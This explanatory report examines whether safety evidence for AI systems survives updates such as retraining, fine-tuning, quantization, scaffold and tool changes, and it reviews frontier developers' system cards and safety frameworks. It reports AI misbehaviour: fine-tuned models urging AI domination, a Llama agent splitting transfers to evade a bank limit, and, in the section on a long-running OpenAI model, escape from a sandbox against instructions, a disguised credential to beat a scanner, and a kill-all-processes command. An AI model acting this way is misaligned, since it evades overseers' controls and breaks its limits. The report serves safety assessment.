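In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this shortcut in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained one network to drive and saved it at five stages of training. Their monitor, which had no learned parts, used lidar (laser distance measurement) to track objects ahead of the car. Its code stayed the same throughout.

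Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. It first drove each scenario without the monitor until it arrived or crashed. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the runs with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but could not cause one by, for example, braking hard in front of another car.

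The table compares the network at its second and fifth stages of training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, then 0.29 | 76%, then 57% | 0.120, then 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, then 0.32 | 73%, then 54% | 0.130, then 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, then 0.51 | 75%, then 60% | 0.173, then 0.204 |
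| Twice both | 0.74, then 0.55 | 74%, then 60% | 0.192, then 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, the calculation for the two stages is:

0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1725

0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.204

The later network crashed 26% less on its own, but the car crashed 18% more. The car's crash rate rose in all four traffic conditions, though only slightly in normal traffic. An engineer who reused the old coverage figure would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km across the four conditions, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

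Coverage changed because it is an average over the hazards the network creates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor prevents 90% of crashes in easy situations and 30% in hard ones. If three quarters of the network's hazards are easy, coverage is 75%. If only half are easy, coverage is 60%, even though the monitor is just as good. The later network must have created more hazards that the monitor couldn't handle, because the car as a whole got worse. If the network had only stopped creating easy hazards, coverage would have fallen without harm.

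This is an unrecorded dependency between two items of evidence. The coverage report depends on which version of the network was driving, but most engineers would link it only to the monitor. The monitor hasn't changed, so the version numbers match and the report looks current. Kelly and McDermid warned that safety arguments usually omit links between items of evidence. This link is especially easy to overlook because people choose a separate monitor so that they can assess it separately.

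Terrosi and colleagues present the result as a "proof of existence". Their simulated car was immature and crashed every few kilometres, and they studied only one monitor and one network, so the experiment doesn't show how common such surprises are in real cars. Training did help overall, since with the monitor on, the fifth version was safer than the first in every condition. But engineers can't assume in a safety case that a better network makes a safer car. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which is a lot more work.

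### Fine-tuning on harmless data

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and testers report how often the models refuse. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical questions would like to keep using those test results as evidence, since nothing in its fine-tuning data concerns refusals.

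The first clear warning came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless public dataset of instructions and answers, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Those models are long out of date, but the effect has also appeared in newer ones. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four newer small models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks fell in 15 of 16 cases.

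| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

The changes are in percentage points. Fine-tuning on maths data did little damage to any of the four models, which is mildly encouraging for carrying evidence over. The code results are less encouraging, because fine-tuning on code caused no change in Qwen3-4B but a 64-point change in Llama-3.2-3B, so a developer could not have assumed that the first result applied to the second model. Each figure comes from a single training run with one recipe, so small differences mean little.

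Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that a release manager might well accept. On prompts about fair lending, however, the share of answers that cited a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. Seth and colleagues call this a collapse, although the model already did badly on fair lending before fine-tuning. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. Even so, the general refusal rate barely reflected the change that mattered most for a lender.

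Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The UltraMedical family became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

All these figures also depend on how safety is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automatic judges score unreliably. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the benchmark or the judge. For example, one of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 79.5% of requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

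### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause failures that, unlike lost refusals, developers may not know to test for. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described one in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it everyday questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were what they call misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving plainly illegal advice. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

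Two control experiments make the result convincing. Models trained in a very similar way on secure code didn't behave like this, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. So the same code could be harmless or harmful depending on the request that came with it, and a reviewer couldn't tell which from a change record that read only "added 6,000 coding examples".

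The tuned models also usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who reran only the refusal tests would probably have seen little wrong.

Later work makes the effect look less general. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on flawed code and on secure code, twice each with different random seeds. They compared the flawed-code and secure-code versions on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models showed the effect with both seeds, and both have over 200 billion parameters. Three showed it with one seed and seven with neither. They add that the original eight questions were chosen for their interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance had given a rate of 6% instead of 20%.

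The proposed cause is too much training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misbehaviour while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because the skill and the misbehaviour weren't separate enough in their own runs with a different model. Either way, the stopping point belongs in the recorded configuration, because one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant harm at step 8 of 40 and clear harm later, on the same data.

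*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, reporting that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and may partly be an artefact of the datasets and tests. That would make narrow training less worrying, but it would also make an update's effects harder to predict from a description of it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that different datasets can lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. Training on insecure code has tended to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice has produced models that recommend harmful things. Researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data has such broad effects.

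The dependency can even run through a dataset that looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. An auditor who read the dataset would find only numbers, but with a trace link to the model that produced it, she would at least know to examine that model.

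### Compressed copies

Engineers usually *quantize* a model, or round its weights, to run it on a phone or laptop. In a 4-bit copy, each weight has one of sixteen values. Aircraft developers may also quantize a network when they convert it for the aircraft's computer. People often check that a quantized language model is still capable but assume that it is still safe.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether answer quality is a reliable proxy for safety in 51 combinations of model and quantization format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held up or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The largest drop in refusals was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points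 while its quality score rose by 8.5.

Milder rounding changed refusal rates much less. In the formats with roughly 5 to 8 bits, no model's refusal rate moved by as much as 3 points, as scored by Kadadekar's language-model judge.

In one test in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared 8-bit copies of three small models with the originals. The copies gave differently worded answers to most prompts, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of them. But the changes went in both directions, and the overall rates stayed about the same. A prompt-by-prompt comparison of two versions will therefore show many apparent regressions even when an update barely changes the overall rates.

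Kaya used the 8-bit copies as a baseline for judging the 4-bit ones. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop with a 95% interval of about 6 to 14 points. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so the drop is not clear evidence that the model became safer. The other two models didn't change significantly on these prompts, and one common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither of the two models Kaya tried it on.

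The study's most useful finding for impact analysis is that two equally large changes to a model's weights can have quite different effects on its behaviour. Kaya shuffled the rounding errors, or replaced them with random noise of the same size, and applied them to the original weights. These changes sometimes increased refusals and sometimes reduced them, with an average effect close to zero. The real rounding errors had a consistent effect, which was already visible at half their actual size.

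Other measurements support the warning against quality scores. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that at 4 bits Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical knowledge better than any other model tested, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10.2% to 74.9% at full precision. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models for social bias and found that at 3 bits they showed bias on 6% to 21% of the test items where they had previously shown none. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text worsened by less than 11% in the most resilient of the three.

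### Changed prompts and tools

A developer can also change a system without changing the model's weights, for example by changing its *scaffold*, the program that controls which prompts the model receives and what happens to its answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models directly and inside three scaffolds. Gringras preregistered the experiment, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

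Two of the scaffolds each lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several agents. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that evidence survived a change, rather than a failure to find a difference.

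The third scaffold split each question into parts, sent them to separate calls of the model and combined the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Some of that drop may come from the measurement, because splitting usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In a separate test, Gringras found that safety scores on the same questions differed by about 5 to 20 points depending on whether the options were included.

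The averages also hide large differences between models. One benchmark measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Inside the splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on it and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The average of those two changes is just 1 point, which would pass the equivalence test even though it describes neither model. (Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, but the overall drop remained when he left that model out.)

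Tools can affect a model's safety more than scaffolds do. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two older models in a simulated bank that limited transfers to $1,000 each and banned splitting payments to get around the limit. The instructions were the same with and without tools. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never wrote anything that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of runs with plain requests, and in 85% when the request described the payment as an internal adjustment. In one example, the model declined to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had them.

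With tools, Mistral 7B never broke the rules on plain requests but did so in 76% of the internal-adjustment runs. Without tools, it broke them in up to 18% of its written answers, depending on the kind of request. The comparison is slightly unfair because a model that can't make transfers can break the rules only in words. This is largely why, in a safety case, a test of what a model writes is weak evidence of what it does once it can act.

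The format of a question can affect whether a fault shows up. When Betley and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models to answer in the form of code, the rate of misaligned answers rose, including in some models that had seemed unaffected. A clean result therefore applies only to the formats tested.

### The case for checking less

Requiring developers to repeat every test after every change can reduce safety, because a developer who can't afford full retesting may leave a known fault in place. Engineers already see this in the "big freeze" on certified products.

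Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose making the work proportionate to the change. They developed AMLAS, and they object that a retrained component currently has to go through all of it again. Their alternative has three stages:

1. The developers build the component and its safety case. They then go through the assumptions in the safety case and create a monitor for each condition that would invalidate it. If engineers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for example, a monitor should notice a child.
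2. When a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to improve the model, people who understand the safety case assess the effect. They may restrict how the system operates instead of retraining it.
3. If they do retrain, they freeze part of the network, train the rest on new data, and repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS.

The monitors are a good idea whatever happens to the rest, because they turn written assumptions into checks a machine can run every day. As with the contracts that Zheng and colleagues propose, someone has to write the assumptions down first.

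The frozen layers are harder to defend as grounds for keeping old results. Freezing guarantees that certain weights are unchanged, but safety depends on what the whole network does, and the retrained layers can use the frozen ones differently. The size of a change is also not a reliable guide to its effects, as Kaya's shuffled rounding errors show. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns in increments, and they report no experiment.

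Developers more commonly use a *regression suite*, a fixed set of tests that they rerun after every change, often with a rule that blocks the release if a score falls below a threshold. Seth and colleagues' software includes such a rule and a way to return to the previous version. As with coverage criteria, the suite can detect only the behaviours it tests for. The general refusal test nearly missed the lending model's bias, and quality scores failed to flag nine of Kadadekar's compressed models.

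Kadadekar offers a first step that requires less testing. When a compressed model starts to lose its refusals, the remaining refusals tend to begin in more varied ways, and a simple score measures this variation. Using the score, Kadadekar flagged all ten risky copies (the nine above and a borderline one) for full safety testing and rated 23 of the other copies as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the score on the same 45 compressed copies, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

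### What would justify carrying evidence over

Some evidence remains valid after an update because it never depended on the part that changed. For example, retraining a detector doesn't invalidate reviewers' checks of the labels on 100,000 images. Picardi and colleagues rightly count such checks as work saved. But a measured miss rate or refusal rate describes one configuration, so a developer who reuses it after an update needs a reason to think the new configuration would have produced the same result.

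The most direct reason is a paired test of the property in the claim. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions and decides beforehand how large a loss would matter. Suppose a harmless update changes the verdict on 10% of prompts, equally often in each direction, which is about what Kaya saw at worst with 8-bit copies. With *n* prompts, random changes of verdict then leave a margin of error of about

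1.645 × √(0.10 / *n*)

at 95% confidence that the true loss is no larger. This is 2.6 percentage points for 400 prompts and 5.2 for 100. A developer who finds no change on 400 prompts can therefore rule out a loss of 5 points, but one who finds no change on 100 can't. The result covers that model, format and set of tools. Gringras's averages and Seth and colleagues' code column are both reasons not to borrow it from another model.

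A record of past updates could justify a lighter check, but the record has to be long. If 20 updates of the same kind have all left a property unchanged, as many as 14% of such updates could still change it, at 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). This bound also assumes that the next update is of the same kind, and the experiments on narrow fine-tuning suggest that developers can't always tell whether it is.

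Where one result multiplies another, as with the driving network and its monitor, the developer has to measure the new combination. She can at least work out in advance what the result must be. With twice the vehicles, the fifth version of the network crashed 0.51 times per km on its own, and the car's previous rate was 0.1725. The monitor's coverage therefore had to be at least

1 − 0.1725 / 0.51 ≈ 66%

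for the update to leave the car no worse off. It was 60%.

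## Frontier AI safety cases and the documents behind them

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish hundreds of pages about safety testing but seldom a full safety case. Most of this material appears in *system cards*, which describe the tests a developer ran on a model before release. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue that particular dangers are small. Both kinds of document draw on a *safety framework*, the company's general policy for assessing and limiting risk. Buhl and colleagues note that a framework covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one system and must also justify the framework. A developer that keeps a model below its own danger thresholds must still explain why a model below them is safe enough.

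### One claim in a system card

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good place to look for links between safety claims and evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade of any developer, partly for its transparency.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) addresses alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The executive summary's argument starts from three premises: that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model on general release; that Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk; and that Opus 5 shows no new alignment properties that concern the company.

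The table shows how well these premises connect the claim to its evidence. It doesn't cover the rest of the card, which describes the evaluations.

| Link | Mark | What the premises give |
|---|---|---|
| From the claim to an argument | Stated | A comparison with Fable 5 |
| From the argument to an earlier assessment | Stated | Anthropic's verdict on Fable 5 |
| From the argument to tests of Opus 5 | Implied | "No new concerning" properties presupposes tests, but the premises name none |
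| From those tests to the version tested | Implied | The product name, without a particular version of the weights |
| From the claim to the safeguards assumed | Absent | Nothing about filters or monitoring |
| From the claim to the released configuration | Absent | No prompts, tools or settings |

The second row concerns an evaluation of a different model, Fable 5, whose card Anthropic had published 45 days earlier. Borrowing that verdict for Opus 5 is reasonable up to a point, because a less capable model can usually do less harm. It also leaves a useful link, since anyone who later revises the Fable 5 verdict can see that it was used for Opus 5.

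But capability and alignment can change independently. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, and that its alignment risk is very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. So the third premise about Opus 5, which needs evidence from Opus 5 itself, matters more than the first.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) had made a similar comparison in May. Such comparisons can also drift over successive models. Suppose a developer accepts each new model if it scores at most 2 points below the last one on a safety test. After five models, the score could be 10 points lower, although every model passed. The developer could prevent this by also comparing each new model with one fixed reference.

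The premises about Opus 5 borrow a verdict about Fable 5 but don't specify which version of Fable 5's safeguards it covers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) covers two configurations of one model, of which Fable 5 is the one for general use. Anthropic amended the card two days after publication because it had replaced the safeguard that restricts the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models. The new version sends such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard, removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the old version, and corrected a passage on model welfare. This is good impact analysis, but it doesn't show whether the borrowed verdict still holds. The change of safeguard may not affect the verdict, but a reader can't tell from the premises.

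A link between a claim and its evidence that is missing from a public document may still exist inside the company. Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists what public readers may be unable to inspect, including the underlying evaluations, the deliberations of safety advisers and the standard used to judge a safeguard adequate. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a safeguard against weapons development could help people evade it.

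### What the changelogs correct

Anthropic prints corrections at the front of its system cards, and these are about the closest thing outsiders have to an audit of a frontier developer's trace links. Two of the corrections fix wrong links of an ordinary kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) had attributed a quotation to that model that came from Opus 4.6, and the Fable 5 card had labelled some figures "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

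Other corrections concern test settings. Fable 5 did best on one business simulation at "high" effort, not "max" as the card had reported. One test of Opus 4.8 had an unlimited budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), but the card had given a limit of one million. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) had restated an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" above a certain capability. The original commitment covered "all future frontier models", so whether it applies to a smaller model depends on the word "frontier".

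None of these errors appears to overturn a safety conclusion, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. Companies that don't publish a changelog may have made just as many.

A threshold can change too. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to new wording in Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover a model that could significantly help people who wanted such weapons, but now covers only one that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and complains that the system card calls the change a clarification while the policy calls it a revision. If he is right, "below the threshold" means different things in two successive cards, so each result needs a link to the version of the policy that applied.

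### Dependencies that are easy to leave out

A name such as "Opus 5" identifies a product, but a safety claim about it can depend on much more:

- *Training data.* This includes small fine-tuning datasets, as the flawed-code experiments showed.
- *Parent models and substitutes.* A model can inherit evidence from an earlier one, as Opus 5 did. It can also hand work to one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz reports that a very broad range of biology questions sends the user to Opus 4.8. A claim about what Fable 5's users can learn about biology therefore depends partly on tests of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic would need to check it again if it chose a different substitute.
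- *Evaluation methods.* A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the skill or because the testers used a poor prompt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it can do.
- *Tools.* OpenAI's models gain access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code when they move from research to staff use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk.
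- *Outside services.* Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice. The owner of the application then can't freeze the configuration she tested.
- *Shared safeguards.* OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses. A flaw in that monitoring would weaken the arguments about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control at the same time. A reader who treats those arguments as separate may count one safeguard three times.

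Srivastava's evidence records, with their expiry dates, could hold all of these, but somebody would still have to think of them.

### What each scheme requires when a model changes

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a frontier model in 2024, when developers had published only a few safety frameworks. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published templates for whole safety cases and four reusable patterns of argument, one of them for systems that keep changing. Their templates sort claims, arguments and evidence into types. Types of argument include comparison with an existing system and demonstration that a system's risk is below a threshold.

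Legal duties now exist alongside these proposals. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. TensorFeed reports that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

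OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian requirements. Its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, went further.

| Scheme | What counts as a change | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues' sample (2024) | Gains beyond a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software, or beyond a set amount of further training | Prepares a new safety case |
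| Lee and colleagues' templates (January 2026) | Each round of design or testing | Updates the safety case, with software that imports new results |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker | Reassesses the risk and updates the model's report |
| California's law | A new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one | Publishes a transparency report by the time of deployment |
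| OpenAI's safety cases for training | A new problem that may invalidate the safety case | Activates a plan to pause the affected training |

The buffers in the 2024 sample work like an expiry date, and a developer can set them before knowing what the next update will be. One buffer allows for further training that uses about 10% of the original training's computing power. Fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples uses far less than that, so the buffer would not have caught the flawed-code models.

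Lee and colleagues want safety claims linked to live measurements from the running system. This is the best way to handle an outside supplier changing a model without notice, because the measurements can shift even if nobody announces the change, but it works only for behaviour that somebody chose to measure. They propose that a government body or accredited third party use a second tool to check submitted safety cases, and that a registry keep the validated versions so overseers can trace changes. Their example is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, a much narrower job than a frontier model's.

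OpenAI's governance framework usefully requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to document its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A team could set up alerts for those conditions. Events that could lead to an updated report include further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

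OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The first exemption is too broad, because it would have covered several of Kadadekar's compressed models, which kept their capabilities but lost many of their refusals. The general duty to respond to weakened evidence could still apply, but only if someone noticed the problem.

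Under California's rule, the developer must make the initial judgment about whether a modification is substantial, much as a carmaker decides whether a change needs a formal request. *Trust but Verify* identifies the level of detail required in safety frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

OpenAI's safety cases go furthest because the procedure can halt a training run, while the other schemes mostly call for a new document. 卜 summarises the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for a Chinese financial news site. Before reinforcement learning starts or continues on a frontier model, the team writes a safety case covering the model's training, containment and monitoring. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the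 chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

The plan to pause covers all training affected by a new problem, so it depends on good trace links. If a security engineer finds a flaw in shared software, somebody has to know which safety cases rely on that software being sound.

In a September document, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It also required a review of the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. Both documents describe procedures, so outsiders can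 use them to judge the process but not any particular safety argument.

### A model that kept trying

Earlier in the year, OpenAI found that a new model can invalidate old tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone on a problem for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not caught.

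In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the work. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces, reassembled them while its program ran, and wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

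Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them. The old evidence therefore depended partly on the models giving up, and nobody seems to have recorded that assumption. Introducing a more persistent model could invalidate the evidence even if OpenAI left every test and sandbox rule unchanged.

The GitHub post also created a dependency between companies. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records cited it. One of those records came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 during an evaluation by another company, Prime Intellect. Opus had read the post and built on it. Without the citation, the evaluators might have taken the whole result as evidence of Opus's own ability.

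OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

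Building tests from real failures is sensible, and OpenAI reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. The replay is weaker evidence because it used situations of the kind that had shaped the new safeguards, so it can't show how they would handle a different kind of failure. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, which could explain some apparent successes. OpenAI gives no counts, so "considerably more" is hard to interpret.

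METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another, so any safety argument that treated them as independent rested on a false assumption.

### Which certification practices transfer

The most serious objection to borrowing from aviation is that certification compares a product with a specification, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover much of what a frontier model can do only after training it.

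The objection is right that nobody can write a complete list of what a chatbot should do, but a developer can still specify what must not happen. Buhl and colleagues' sample sets the objective of keeping a system's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. OpenAI's governance framework similarly covers risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Requirements like these give a safety argument a definite top-level claim. They don't provide the levels below it, where an aviation engineer would have detailed requirements and code, and they cover only the harms that somebody has listed.

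Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) remark in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about how to build such arguments is still young. Not all of the practices below need a full specification.

#### Grading by severity

Frontier developers already grade models by how dangerous their capabilities are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to be graded Critical for cybersecurity. Grading helps developers focus their effort on the most dangerous models. OpenAI is also right to assign the higher grade in some cases where it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

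Aviation's practice of grading software transfers to frontier AI better than the requirements attached to each grade. In aviation, a software level determines which of DO-178C's objectives apply. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the numbers AI developers commit to in advance are for how capable a model must be before they act. Its author searched the literature, with help from Claude, and found no comparable numbers for how good the safeguards must then be. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with the companies to develop shared practices, which could later inform formal standards. The institute, a UK government body, isn't trying to make these practices compulsory.

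Developers also need to grade incidents by the harm they could have caused. One action that OpenAI's new safeguards missed was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the incident as low severity. The possible damage may also have been small, but an aviation assessor would start from that possible damage and disregard the lucky timeout.

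#### Accounting for unrequested functions

Aviation engineers must explain any code that doesn't trace to a requirement, or show that it does no harm. Nearly every dangerous ability in a frontier model also lacks a corresponding requirement. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can end up with a model that can help with weapons without ever specifying that ability.

Evaluations for dangerous capabilities therefore do a similar job to the search for unexplained code, since both put the burden on the developer to look for functions she didn't intend. The method works poorly for models, though. An engineer can list every line of code that her tests didn't run, but there is no such list for a model's untested abilities. A developer can report which harms she tested for and which she didn't, and should treat a clean result as covering only those she tested for.

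#### Service history

Catastrophes are far too rare for a record of safe operation to say much about them. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in ten million years, a developer would need

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million years

of operation without one. Opus 4.8 had been out for 57 days when Anthropic released Opus 5.

Smaller failures are different, because a popular model can handle millions of sessions in a week. If monitoring finds no failure of a certain kind in *n* independent sessions, and would detect each such failure with probability *d*, the true rate is at most about

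3 / (*n* × *d*)

at 95% confidence. A million sessions with monitoring that catches half of the failures would support a rate of at most 6 per million. This could be good evidence about, for example, attempts to bypass a sandbox, as long as the version, tools and kind of work stay the same. OpenAI wrote in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. Without *n* and *d*, nobody outside the company can turn that into a bound.

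The value of *d* is also hard to know for misuse, because people who want help with a weapon try not to be noticed.

#### Limits on use

Aviation rules allow software with a limited record where it can't do much damage, and let developers leave unused functions in a program if a mechanism keeps them switched off. Frontier developers restrict use in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes two forms of one model, and the form for general use has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI offers some of its cyber and life-science capabilities only to people it has vetted.

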